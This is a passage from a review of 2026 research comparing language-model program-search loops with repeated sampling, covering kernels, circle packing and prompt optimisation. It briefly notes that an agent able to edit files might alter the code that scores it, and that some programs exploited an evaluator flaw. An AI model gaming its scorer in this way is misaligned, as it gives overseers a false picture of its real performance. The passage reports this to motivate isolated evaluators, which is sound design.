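| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest, fishing nets (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
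| Programming contest, production planning, millions (higher is better) | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The first problem, from 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two halves so that no difference between a number in one half and a number in the other occurs too often. The TriMul kernel performs a step in protein-structure prediction, and its earlier record was the best human entry in a competition.

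TTT-Discover did not set a record on the second convolution problem. It matched the best known circle packings and failed to beat the best human entry on another kernel task. A system called Hyra has since beaten TTT-Discover's two mathematical records by small margins.

The samples in the third column came from the same model without any training or archive. On the Erdős problem, they beat AlphaEvolve, so part of the improvement there comes from using a newer model. On the cell data, OpenEvolve with the same model scored 0.70, so little of the improvement there can come from training. A biologist who reviewed that result warned that a better score on the benchmark may not lead to new biological insight.

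A run cost about $500 for generating text and training the model, excluding the cost of running the candidate programs. In the mathematical problems, each program could take ten minutes, so running 25,600 of them could take nearly 4,300 hours.

### Learning or just more search?

The clearest evidence comes from the TriMul task, where Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched off training in one version and the reuse of earlier programs in another. All versions made the same number of attempts.

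| Training | Reuse of earlier programs | Best kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5,352 |
| Raises the average | None | 5,329 |
| Favours the best | None | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Raises the average | Yes | 1,986 |
| Favours the best, β fixed at 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Favours the best, β adjusted | Yes | 1,203 |

Without reuse, training achieved almost nothing. Reuse alone made the kernel 2.6 times as fast, and training that favoured the best attempts then cut the remaining time by 42%. Ordinary training, which raises the average, cut it by only 4%. A simpler rule for choosing parents, which usually picked the best program, produced a kernel that ran in 1,329 microseconds, so the details of the rule mattered less than having an archive. Each result comes from a single run on one task, but most of the differences are large.

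Yuksekgonul and colleagues also compared their system with ThetaEvolve, using a model of the same size:

| | First convolution problem (lower is better) | Second convolution problem (higher is better) | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThetaEvolve | 1.50681 | 0.9468 | 33,280 |
| TTT-Discover | 1.50525 | 0.9472 | 25,600 |

The TTT-Discover paper describes this in places as a comparison with the same model, but ThetaEvolve used a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had trained further, and TTT-Discover used the original, which is reportedly weaker. That should have favoured ThetaEvolve, though TTT-Discover's programs could run for 600 seconds and ThetaEvolve's for only 350. The result on the first problem is decent evidence for TTT-Discover's method as a whole, but the gap on the second is too small to mean much.

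In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) compared learning with search more cleanly, on a different kind of problem. Like Eureka, their system DERL searches for reward functions, but it uses them to train a language model on the GSM8K maths problems. The proposer combines four simple checks into a formula, including whether the answer is correct and whether the reply contains step markers such as "Step 1". To score a formula, the system trains a model with it and measures that model's accuracy on problems set aside for this. The proposer then learns from these scores.

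Cheng, Li and colleagues gave three proposers the same search budget and the same building blocks:

| Proposer | Accuracy with its best reward function |
|---|---|
| Small model, trained during the search | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, shown the previous scores but not trained | 77.2% |
| The same small model, never trained (random search) | 76.5% |
| No search, reward for correct answers only | 75.8% |

The first and third rows use the same half-billion-parameter model and differ only in whether it learns, so the gain of 2.7 points isn't due to extra trials. The average quality of the learning model's proposals also rose during the search, from 75.1% to 78.3%, while GPT-4o's stayed between 76.2% and 77.0%. The differences are small, though, and GPT-4o was already an old model. The proposer also had only to arrange four given pieces, and a model this small could hardly have written a GPU kernel.

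### Training only an adviser

When a small model has to write complicated code, a good idea often fails because of a bug. The reward then mostly measures whether the code ran, so the model learns little about which ideas are good. Training a large model avoids this but costs more. In two systems from 2026, a small model therefore learns to suggest what to change, and a large, fixed model writes the code.

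Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve++*, used advisers with 4 and 8 billion parameters and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the programs. Their tasks included designing a recommendation system and predicting the effects of protein mutations, where testing one candidate could take up to 20 minutes. They could test only 8 candidates per training step, compared with 512 in TTT-Discover.

Because there are so few candidates, the way the adviser earns credit changes during the search. Early on, credit depends on how far a candidate scores above or below the group's average. Later it depends increasingly on how much the candidate raises the best score in smaller groups drawn from the same candidates. For example, the four earlier attempts, which scored 0.50, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, form six groups of two. The best attempt raises the top score in its three pairs by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so its credit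 is 0.5/6, or 0.083. The attempt that scored 0.60 raises the top score in two pairs by 0.1 each and gets 0.033. The other two get nothing. The real system uses groups of four drawn from eight candidates, so the three worst can never come first. It then rescales both kinds of credit to give them comparable weight.

On all three tasks, this worked better than training the adviser with TTT-Discover's objective, ThetaEvolve's objective or the best-in-group credit alone. TTT-Discover's objective was the least stable, perhaps because one lucky result can dominate a group of eight. On two of the tasks, training also led to better solutions than a loop with no training. On the third, spreading experts over GPUs, the untrained loop reached the same plateau but took twice as many attempts. Yan and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat any of the experiments, so it isn't clear how much of this was luck.

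Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, report a larger effect. Their system, Guidance-TTT, trains an adviser with 8 or 14 billion parameters and has the open model GLM-5.2 write the code. One of their tasks was to write a program that packs irregular pieces tightly, where the score is roughly the percentage of space filled. They compared four versions, all with the 8-billion-parameter model:

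| Version | Packing score (higher is better) | TriMul kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adviser, GLM-5.2 writes the code | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Untrained adviser, GLM-5.2 writes the code | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Trained adviser that also sees a second parent's summary | 82.12 | 1,167 |
| Small model trained to write the code itself | 41.63 | 9,665 |

The fair comparison is between the first two rows, where training gained 7 points on one task and 2% on the other. But differences of this size are hard to trust, because adding one short summary to the prompt (third row) lowered the packing score by nearly 10 points and left the trained adviser below the untrained one. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether the summary did harm or whether scores vary this much anyway. We can't learn much about training from the very poor scores in the last row, because GLM-5.2 is a far better programmer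 than the small model.

Jiang and colleagues also claim that Guidance-TTT costs less than TTT-Discover. With gpt-oss-120b writing the code, Guidance-TTT scored 83.19 on packing for about $120, while TTT-Discover trained the same model and scored 83.72 for $283. But Guidance-TTT made only 3,840 attempts, compared with TTT-Discover's 25,600. Each attempt cost about 3 cents with Guidance-TTT and 1 cent with TTT-Discover, so the saving came entirely from making fewer attempts. A fairer test would also report TTT-Discover's score after it had spent $120.

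### Training the writer of the search procedure

*HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write the *harness* instead of the solution itself. The harness is everything around the model that solves the problem: its instructions, its tools, and the rules for when to restart or stop. For circle packing, a harness might include a tool that finds overlapping circles, or advice to fill the edges first.

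Each round of the search goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes up to 32 harnesses.
2. A second, fixed model works on the problem with each harness, and may call the evaluator up to 20 times.
3. The system rewards each harness according to how much of the remaining gap to a published result it closed.
4. The proposer trains on these rewards, and the next round starts from the best solution so far.

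The rewards are noisy because the same harness can lead to a good solution one time and a poor one the next. To limit the effect of this noise, the system ignores very small differences in reward between harnesses and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would magnify them.

With a 9-billion-parameter model solving the problems, the original harness packed 26 circles whose radii added up to 1.478. Rewriting the harness without training the proposer raised this sum to 2.370, and also training the proposer raised it to 2.636, which matches the best results from other systems. Across 13 tasks, training did better than rewriting alone on 11, tied on one and did slightly worse on one.

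The researchers also compared training the harness writer with training the problem solver, giving each 320 attempts. Training the harness writer worked much better on both problems. But training the solver normally uses 25,600 attempts, so the comparison mainly shows which method improves faster early on.

A harness has the advantage that people can read it and use it with other models. When Ma, Cao and colleagues gave the harnesses to five models that had not been used in the training, average scores rose by 1 to 13 points. The model that used the new tools most often improved the most. All these results come from single runs.

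### Agents that test before they submit

In most of the systems so far, a fixed program decides when to call the model, which parent to show it and when to test the result. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, handed these decisions to a coding agent. AVO, which NVIDIA published in March 2026, stands for agentic variation operator. In their notation, older systems produce a new candidate by

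Generate(Sample(archive)),

where the model does only the generating. AVO replaces both steps with

Agent(archive, reference material, evaluator).

The agent may take many actions before it submits a candidate. It can read any earlier version, look things up in hardware manuals, run the evaluator, find out why a change failed and try again. The system accepts the candidate if its results are correct and it is at least as fast as the best version so far. A separate supervisor suggests new directions when the agent gets stuck or keeps repeating unsuccessful approaches.

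Chen, Ye and colleagues used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up attention, the operation by which a language model relates tokens to one another. This was hard because engineers had already spent months tuning the two leading attention kernels for NVIDIA's B200 chip. The agent's reference material included the source code of one of them, FlashAttention-4. In seven days the agent explored more than 500 ideas and submitted 40 accepted versions.

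One of its changes shows what measurements add. Registers are a chip's fastest storage, and each processing unit has a fixed number to divide among groups of threads called warps. The agent's kernel used the same division as FlashAttention-4:

| Job | Warps | Registers each, before | Registers each, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing attention weights | 8 | 192 | 184 |
| Rescaling the output | 4 | 80 | 88 |
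| Other work | 4 | 48 | 56 |
| Total | 16 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

A profile, a record of what the chip did during a run, showed that the rescaling warps had run out of registers and were moving values to slower memory. The first eight warps had registers to spare. After the agent reassigned some of these to the rescaling warps, the kernel ran 2.1% faster when every token could attend to every other, and about as fast as before when tokens could attend only to earlier ones. Without the profile, a model would have had to guess that registers were the problem.

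Of the changes that the researchers measured separately, removing a check produced the largest gain. The kernel sometimes has to rescale its running result, and an earlier version checked whether this was necessary and skipped it if not. But the check made threads wait for each other. The agent instead had the kernel multiply every time, by 1 if nothing needed to change. This made the kernel 8.1% faster in the first setting and 1.6% faster in the second.

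The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, though in some settings the difference was within measurement noise. The researchers measured its speed on the same cases the agent had worked on, so the kernel may be specialised for them. But it seems useful more widely, since the agent needed only 30 minutes to adapt it to a related form of attention, where it was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN.

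These results show that an agent can do expert work, but not that it beats a fixed loop. To test that, Chen, Ye and colleagues compared AVO with three earlier systems, including OpenEvolve, on three other kernel tasks. Given the same amount of time, AVO did about 31% better than the best of them. It may also have cost more, since an agent may use far more tokens per hour than a loop that spends much of its time waiting for the evaluator.

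Search systems still need design when the agent makes the decisions. *EurekAgent* (2026) argues that this work is moving from prescribing the agent's steps to building its environment. Its own system limits what the agent can access, runs the evaluator separately, keeps a file history and tracks the budget. The separate evaluator matters more than it did before, because an agent that can edit files might otherwise edit the code that scores it.

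### Results from single prompts

Some open problems needed none of these methods. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

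So we can no longer assume that an open problem takes an elaborate search to solve. When a search loop solves one, the same model might have been able to solve it from one good prompt.

But a model can search even when it's prompted only once. Reasoning models search within a single reply, and OpenAI's model worked on thousands of problems and made progress on about 9% of them. No one ran the same model in a loop on the same problems, so we don't know how many more it would have solved that way.

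The manuscripts also provide little evidence about the problems people built program search to solve. A kernel or a packing is easy to score, unlike half a proof, and each small improvement gives the next attempt a better starting point. In the TriMul experiment, the best kernel from 25,600 separate attempts took 5,352 microseconds, while the same model reached 2,061 microseconds just by building on its earlier programs.

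## 2026: comparisons with simple sampling at equal cost

Loops don't always beat repeated sampling, although independent attempts did very badly on the TriMul kernel. In 2026 several groups compared the two approaches on the same budget. Sampling did about as well as an elaborate search system on well-known mathematical problems, but a simple loop did better than sampling on two engineering problems.

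### Four open systems

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so these comparisons use open systems. Four of them, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, run the same basic loop and differ mainly in how they choose parents and how they respond when scores stop improving.

OpenEvolve is the closest to AlphaEvolve. It combines islands with a MAP-Elites grid, and by default it refines good programs about 70% of the time and explores otherwise. It spreads its attempts evenly over the islands unless the user supplies another rule. *OpenEvolve* (2025), the article that announced the system, describes packing 26 circles in two phases. The starting program scored about 1.87, and after 100 generations the search had a grid of circles that scored 2.32. The developers then added an island, lowered the share of refinement to 60% and changed the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques. In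 this second phase the search reached 2.634 with a program that passes the centres and radii to a standard numerical optimiser, an idea that came at least partly from the developers.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, tried to reduce the number of candidates a search needs. Their system chooses parents at random, with weights

*wᵢ* = σ(λ(*Fᵢ* − median score)) × 1/(1 + *Nᵢ*).

*Fᵢ* is the program's score, *Nᵢ* is the number of candidates it has already produced, and λ sets how strongly the score counts. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 for a median program. A very good program with a σ of 0.88 that has produced nine candidates has a weight of 0.088. A median program that has produced one candidate has a weight of 0.25, so it is almost three times as likely to become the parent.

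ShinkaEvolve also avoids running near-copies. If a candidate's code is very similar to an existing program's, a language model judges whether the difference matters. The system learns which of several models produce the largest improvements and calls those more often. Periodically, a model summarises what has worked and adds recommendations to the prompt. Lange and colleagues reported that ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing with only 150 candidates.

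AdaEvolve changes its settings during the search. For each island it keeps a running average *G* of the squared relative improvements, and it explores with probability

*I* = 0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √*G*).

When the system explores, it picks a parent at random and asks the model for a different approach. Otherwise it favours high-scoring parents and asks for refinements. It also gives more attempts to islands that have improved recently, and opens a new island when all of them stall. If progress is still slow, it uses a separate model call to analyse the failed attempts and suggest a new tactic.

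The formula changes the chance of exploring less than its description suggests. Even if an island improved by 10% at every step, √*G* would be 0.1 and the chance of exploring would fall only from 70% to about 65%. *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports that replacing this rule with a fixed 30% chance lowered the average circle-packing score from 2.629 to 2.591. But the adaptive version would explore about 70% of the time for most of a run, so its higher score may come from exploring more rather than from adapting.

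Removing the suggested tactics lowered the score the most, to 2.521. In one run, the search stalled at 2.5414 until one of the suggested tactics was to use a numerical optimiser, the same idea that OpenEvolve's developers had added by hand. The search was probably stuck on a 5 × 5 grid of circles of radius 0.1, with one smaller circle in the gap between four of them. The radii in the grid add up to 2.5, and the smaller circle adds 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.0414. OpenEvolve's best score in the same tests was also 2.541.

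*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting a model rewrite the search strategy, the code that chooses parents and decides what kind of change to request. EvoX runs each strategy for a tenth of the budget. If the best score has hardly improved, GPT-5 writes a new strategy based on the results of earlier ones and the current state of the archive, which carries over. The first strategy chooses parents at random. With Gemini 3 Pro, this alone gave large improvements on Cloudcast, the problem of transferring data cheaply between clouds.

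AdaEvolve and EvoX did better than the older systems on most tasks in their developers' tests. For the mathematical and systems problems, the tests used only three runs of 100 iterations per model, so one unusually good run can make the average misleading. On PRISM, the problem of placing AI models on GPUs, EvoX averaged 27.67 with GPT-5, and its best run scored 30.52. The other two runs must have averaged about 26.25, almost the same as ShinkaEvolve's 26.26.

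These tests also provide little evidence about how search compares with simple sampling. On 172 computer science problems, AdaEvolve averaged 61.3 points out of 100 and GPT-5 alone averaged 20.6, but AdaEvolve made 50 calls per problem and GPT-5 made one.

### Nine problems at 20 dollars each

Gideoni and colleagues made the fairer comparison in February 2026. They took nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work and spent $20 per problem on each of three methods:

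- *Independent sampling* is best-of-N sampling, with up to 2,000 programs.
- *Sequential sampling* draws 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran, and puts them in the next prompt with their scores. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch. It never favours the better programs.
- ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 rounds.

The two simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve could choose between Pro and two cheaper Gemini 2.5 models. All three methods received the same kind of prompt, with very little advice on how to solve the problem. The researchers adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults were not competitive.

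Here are six of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution problem (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second convolution problem (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
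| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied on two. Sequential sampling beat it on four and tied on two. The simple methods were also faster because many of their programs can run at the same time. They took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

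AlphaEvolve stayed well ahead on the kissing number and on sums and differences of sets, so the results don't show that $20 of sampling can replace it. Its lead doesn't show that its search method is better, because it probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

The study's main weakness is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. In a separate test on circle packing, also with little advice in the prompt, only one of three ShinkaEvolve runs found the best packing, so a single run can make the system look better or worse than it is. The results are good evidence that ShinkaEvolve has no large, consistent advantage on these problems, but they can't establish which method is slightly better.

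Gideoni and colleagues found the same pattern on ten programming-contest problems with no known perfect solution. Each method wrote 50 programs per problem, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. This may be because ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits a program when a complete rewrite would be better, or because building every program on earlier ones can commit the search to a poor approach.

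In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, the simple methods were compared with AIDE, a system designed for such competitions. Sequential sampling did at least as well as AIDE on six, but independent sampling did so on only two. The simple methods' first programs almost never ran, because the data had quirks that the descriptions didn't mention, so the researchers added a step in which the model used the error messages to fix its program.

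### Hints and search spaces

Two further experiments tested which factors other than the search method affect results. In the first, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing with its usual prompt, which includes the best known score, advice to place circles at corners and edges, and a recommendation to use a numerical optimiser. All three runs found the best packing, compared with one of three without the hints.

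Six runs are weak evidence by themselves. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, there would be a 20% chance that those four included all three runs with hints. But the experiment shows why a comparison is unfair if only one system gets the hints.

Giving every method the same hints doesn't fully solve the problem. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, scores fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes their system tended to make.

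The second experiment changed the search space of a problem about a function and its Fourier transform. The goal is for both functions to stop being negative as close to zero as possible, and the score is the product of the two distances. In the original formulation, a solution adds up four fixed building blocks, and the search chooses how much of each to use. AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521 this way, and all three methods matched that. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight building blocks and rescaled them to avoid rounding problems. All three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

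As in the example of two circles in a square, the formulation of the problem had limited the best possible score. Every solution with four building blocks is also a solution with eight, so allowing eight cannot make that score worse.

Restricting the search space had the opposite effect. When the researchers limited the Erdős overlap problem to functions with ten steps, every method got 0.3824, worse than the 0.381 they had reached without the limit. When no circle in the packing problem could have a radius above 0.1, every method again got the same score. (The published figure is 2.514, but the plain grid obeys this limit and scores 2.5414, so two digits may have changed places.)

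Sometimes the model, rather than the search space, limits a search. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the same Fourier problem with the same prompts and evaluator. The best of five runs reached 0.3521 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.3288 with Gemini 3 Flash, where lower is better. The evaluator therefore accepted better solutions than the older model found.

The details of a loop can matter too. TurboEvolve asks for several different programs in one reply, and asks for more when an island stalls. Yang, Zhong and colleagues compared this with asking for the same number of programs in separate calls, each with the same parent and examples. After about 800 programs, the average was 0.3306 with joint replies (standard deviation 0.003) and 0.3474 with separate calls (0.004), so the difference is unlikely to be luck. A model that writes several programs together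 can make them differ, whereas separate calls may keep returning the same idea. The comparison covers one problem and one model, but it is a counterexample to the view that loops are interchangeable once the search space is fixed.

### Forty runs of each system

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (September 2026) examined how much a ranking of systems depends on the number and length of runs. They ran OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX 40 times on each of five tasks, using GPT-5 mini and 200 steps per run, for a total of 8,000 candidates per system and task.

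Let *f*(*xᵢ,ₛ*) be the score of the candidate from step *s* of run *i*. The best score in that run after *t* steps is

*Mᵢ*(*t*) = max of *f*(*xᵢ,ₛ*) for *s* = 1, …, *t*.

The best score over *k* runs is then

*Bₖ*(*t*) = max of *Mᵢ*(*t*) for *i* = 1, …, *k*,

and the budget is *k* × *t*. A user with a budget of 800 candidates could choose 4 runs of 200 steps, 40 runs of 20, or anything in between.

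The researchers could compare all these choices without new experiments. For each *k* and *t*, they cut the recorded runs off at step *t* and averaged the best score over every possible group of *k* runs. No random sampling is necessary. If *m*₍ⱼ₎ is the *j*th lowest of the 40 scores, it is the best in a group when the other *k* − 1 members come from the *j* − 1 runs below it. The average is therefore

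Σⱼ *m*₍ⱼ₎ × C(*j* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(40, *k*).

With four runs scoring 1, 2, 3 and 6, and groups of two, the same method gives 2 × 1/6 + 3 × 2/6 + 6 × 3/6, or 4.33.

The table shows the average result of one full-length run and the best result of all 40. Higher is better throughout. The Cloudcast scores are in thousandths and the Heilbronn scores in hundredths:

| Task | OpenEvolve, 1 run → 40 | AdaEvolve, 1 run → 40 | EvoX, 1 run → 40 |
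|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | 1.33 → 1.52 | 1.50 → 1.59 | 1.19 → 1.82 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 2.93 → 3.39 | 3.04 → 3.50 | 2.96 → 3.52 |
| PRISM | 26.240 → 26.256 | 26.285 → 26.788 | 26.254 → 26.256 |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.547 → 2.623 | 2.614 → 2.636 | 2.614 → 2.636 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX is the worst choice for a single run but the best for 40 runs when only the best result counts. Its typical result is poor, but its results vary more than those of the other methods. The ranking also changed with the number of runs on transaction scheduling, the fifth task, but some programs there exploited a flaw in the evaluator.

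Each right-hand figure is the score of a single run, the luckiest in the only group of 40. EvoX's lead over AdaEvolve on the Heilbronn problem is less than 1% and could easily disappear in a repeat, so it is safer to conclude that one run per system is too few to rank the systems.

Longer runs often did not improve the score. On Cloudcast, AdaEvolve reached its best score with 40 runs of 83 steps, so the remaining 117 steps of each run added nothing. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve stopped improving after 40 steps. On PRISM, with a budget of 800 candidates, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. This difference matters little in practice, because both systems score almost the same on PRISM however the user divides the budget.

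A better model may help more than longer runs or more of them. With GPT-5 mini, EvoX scored no higher than 26.256 on PRISM in 8,000 attempts, while one of the three GPT-5 runs noted above reached 30.52 within 100 iterations.

Oved and colleagues recommend reporting results for every combination of run length and number of runs. These results can be calculated from existing runs, but few teams can afford 40 runs of every system. No one yet knows how to predict the best combination for a new problem. The study also compares loops only with one another, so it does not test whether they beat independent sampling.

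### Where feedback beat sampling

Two other studies from 2026 made that comparison, and the loop did better in both. *FunL2O* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks that help conventional solvers. In the relevant experiment, a network takes a linear program (a problem of minimising a linear function under linear constraints) and predicts a starting point, so the solver needs fewer iterations. The candidates are feature functions, the code that turns the problem into numbers for the network. To score one, the system retrains the network, which takes about 15 minutes on a GPU.

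The loop ran for eight rounds of six candidates and put the best two programs so far, with their scores, in each prompt. Independent sampling used the same model and also produced 48 candidates, but each prompt showed only the hand-written feature function. The solver saved 35.89% of its iterations with the hand-written function, 44.42% with the best independent sample and 52.23% with the best program from the loop. Independent sampling therefore achieved slightly more than half of the loop's gain over the hand-written function.

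The other half is less certain than it looks. Li, Cai and colleagues repeated the search with three other models and remeasured the hand-written function each time. It saved 41.95%, 44.23% and 42.94%. The function was written in advance, so the choice of model can't affect it, and the differences presumably come from retraining the network. They are as large as the loop's lead over sampling. In another test, adding random features to the network's input saved 45.19%, about as much as the best independent sample. The comparison favours feedback, but it needs repeating on more tasks.

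The evidence is stronger in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026). Its programs divide a mobile network's capacity among services, called slices. Four slices have guaranteed speeds, but the network can't meet all four guarantees at once, even with perfect reception. The program has to choose which ones to meet as reception changes, and it gets information about each change one step late.

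Each method produced 64 candidates per run with Claude Haiku 4.5, and had ten runs. The loop began with 16 independent programs, followed by 12 rounds of four edits to programs drawn from the best four. The edit prompts included the parent's score and details such as how often each slice missed its target. The researchers then tested the winning programs on 200 new simulations. In the table, 0% is the score of a simple rule with fixed thresholds and 100% is the score of a controller that always knows the current reception:

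| Method | Average result |
|---|---|
| 64 independent programs | 16.3% |
| Loop, no starting program | 32.1% |
| Loop, starting from the simple rule | 51.0% |
| Expert rule written by hand | 58.9% |
| Loop, starting from the expert rule | 64.9% |

The loop did twice as well as independent sampling. Results varied a lot between runs, and the gap is only about twice its standard error, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger. The starting program mattered at least as much as the feedback. The simple rule scores 0%, but its code contains the formula that links reception to data speed, which the prompt left out. Starting from it gave the model useful information as well as a program to edit.

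In an easier version with one guaranteed slice, the program should abandon the guarantee when reception is too poor to meet it. None of 144 programs written from a single prompt beat a fixed division of capacity, which scored 0.930. The best of them scored 0.905, while the loop found a program that scored 0.940. Many of the first programs had the right idea, especially when the prompt described the network confidently, but none set the reception threshold correctly.

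### Why the results might differ

These studies conflict less than they seem to. Gideoni and colleagues mainly tested whether an elaborate system beats simple methods, and one of those simple methods, the sequential one, was a loop. It did better than independent sampling on four of the nine mathematical problems, tied on three and did worse on two. The loops in the two engineering studies were also simple. So a loop can be useful even when complicated rules for running it add little.

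None of these studies directly tested why feedback helped more on some problems, so the following reasons are inferences.

The most likely reason is that some programs can score their own results while they run. A circle-packing program can calculate the overlaps and add up the radii, so it can try thousands of arrangements in the five minutes it has. A network controller can't run the simulator to test its own thresholds, and a feature function can't retrain the neural network, so only the outer loop can use the results to improve these programs.

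The earlier TTT-Discover results fit this explanation. Independent samples came close to the full system on the Erdős problem, where a program can calculate its own score, but fell far behind on the TriMul kernel, where the score comes from the evaluator's timing. The machine-learning competitions fit less well, because independent sampling usually did worse than AIDE even though a program can check its accuracy on held-out data. Perhaps training a model takes so long that a program can try only a few alternatives.

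The number and quality of the samples probably matter too. Gideoni and colleagues could draw 2,000 programs from a strong model, while the network study drew 64 from a small one. When a weak model makes only a few attempts, a single reply rarely contains a complete solution, so keeping partial progress helps more. But this can't be the whole explanation if the FunL2O result holds up, because that comparison used Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model.

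Both engineering studies also removed the earlier programs and the feedback together, so it is unclear whether the model needed the scores and diagnostics or mostly needed good code to build on.

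## Autumn 2026: inherited programs versus richer feedback

Unlike independent sampling, a loop gives the model an earlier program to edit and information about that program's errors. Yang and Shi varied these two separately in October 2026. In their short searches, editing the best program so far mattered much more than getting more detail about the errors. A September 2026 study of a different kind of problem did get better results by adding feedback.

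### The case for showing every error

GEPA, which improves prompts with written feedback, shows the model three examples at a time. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too few. They calculate that GEPA needs about 15 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing every type of error, and argue that until then it keeps adding rules that treat symptoms. (Seven equally common types would take about 11 rounds, and rare ones take longer.) In their system, a model first sorts all the errors into three to seven patterns, and other calls then write new prompts.

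The evidence that sorting errors helps on its own is weak. On a test of classifying 500 tweets, GEPA scored 68.6% and the full ESPO system 74.8%. Adding only error sorting to GEPA raised its score by 2.0 points, less than the test's 4-point margin of error. All these versions also built on earlier prompts, so we can't tell from this test how much of the progress came from reusing them.

### Two kinds of parent, six kinds of feedback

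Yang and Shi ran 1,750 searches on nine tasks and registered their hypotheses before each batch. The candidate is a prompt in seven tasks and a Python function in two. One prompt has to get a model to identify the type of a string, such as an IPv4 address or a US-style date, with exactly the right label. Another has to get it to answer customers according to company policies that the starting prompt doesn't mention. One of the functions converts text such as "1h 30m" into seconds.

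Each search repeats these steps:

1. Take a parent, which is always the starting program in one version and the best program so far in the other.
2. Show the proposer the parent and feedback on its errors.
3. Score the new candidate on all the search examples, and keep it as the best only if it beats the old best.
4. Stop when every example is right, or after 8 evaluations for prompts and 12 for functions.

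The best candidate then takes a separate test. The table gives average test accuracy on the seven main tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, from ten runs per task:

| Feedback | Always edits the starting program | Edits the best so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | not tested |
| First four failures | 0.633 | 0.946 |
| Four failures that look different | 0.694 | 0.940 |
| Four random examples, right or wrong | 0.686 | 0.886 |
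| Summary of all failures | 0.671 | 0.864 |
| Summary of all failures, with the expected answers | 0.789 | 0.928 |

With inheritance, each proposal edits the best program so far. This raised accuracy by 0.238 on average over the first four kinds of feedback in the table, and by 0.222 over five tasks on a second model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Even when the loop with inheritance received the narrowest feedback, four raw failures, it beat the best loop without inheritance by 0.157, although that loop received a summary of every failure in every round.

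The gain from inheritance varied a lot between tasks. On two of the seven, the model scored 0.9 or more without any feedback, so there was almost nothing to gain. On the other five, the gain ranged from 0.160 to 0.492. If we treat the seven tasks as a sample of all the tasks someone might try, the 95% interval for the average gain is 0.104 to 0.363.

A stronger proposer didn't make up for the lack of inheritance. Yang and Shi replaced GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1 as the proposer on three tasks, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. Inheritance still added 0.380 to accuracy. Both models are old, though, and a 2026 model might write all the rules correctly in one attempt.

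### Solved errors leave the list

Showing the model four failures at a time can be enough. Suppose a prompt has to handle twelve types of error, with one example of each. The feedback shows the first four failures, and the model always writes correct rules for them.

| Round | Errors shown, no inheritance | Types solved | Errors shown, with inheritance | Types solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 4 | 1–4 | 4 |
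| 2 | 1–4 | 4 | 5–8 | 8 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 4 | 9–12 | 12 |

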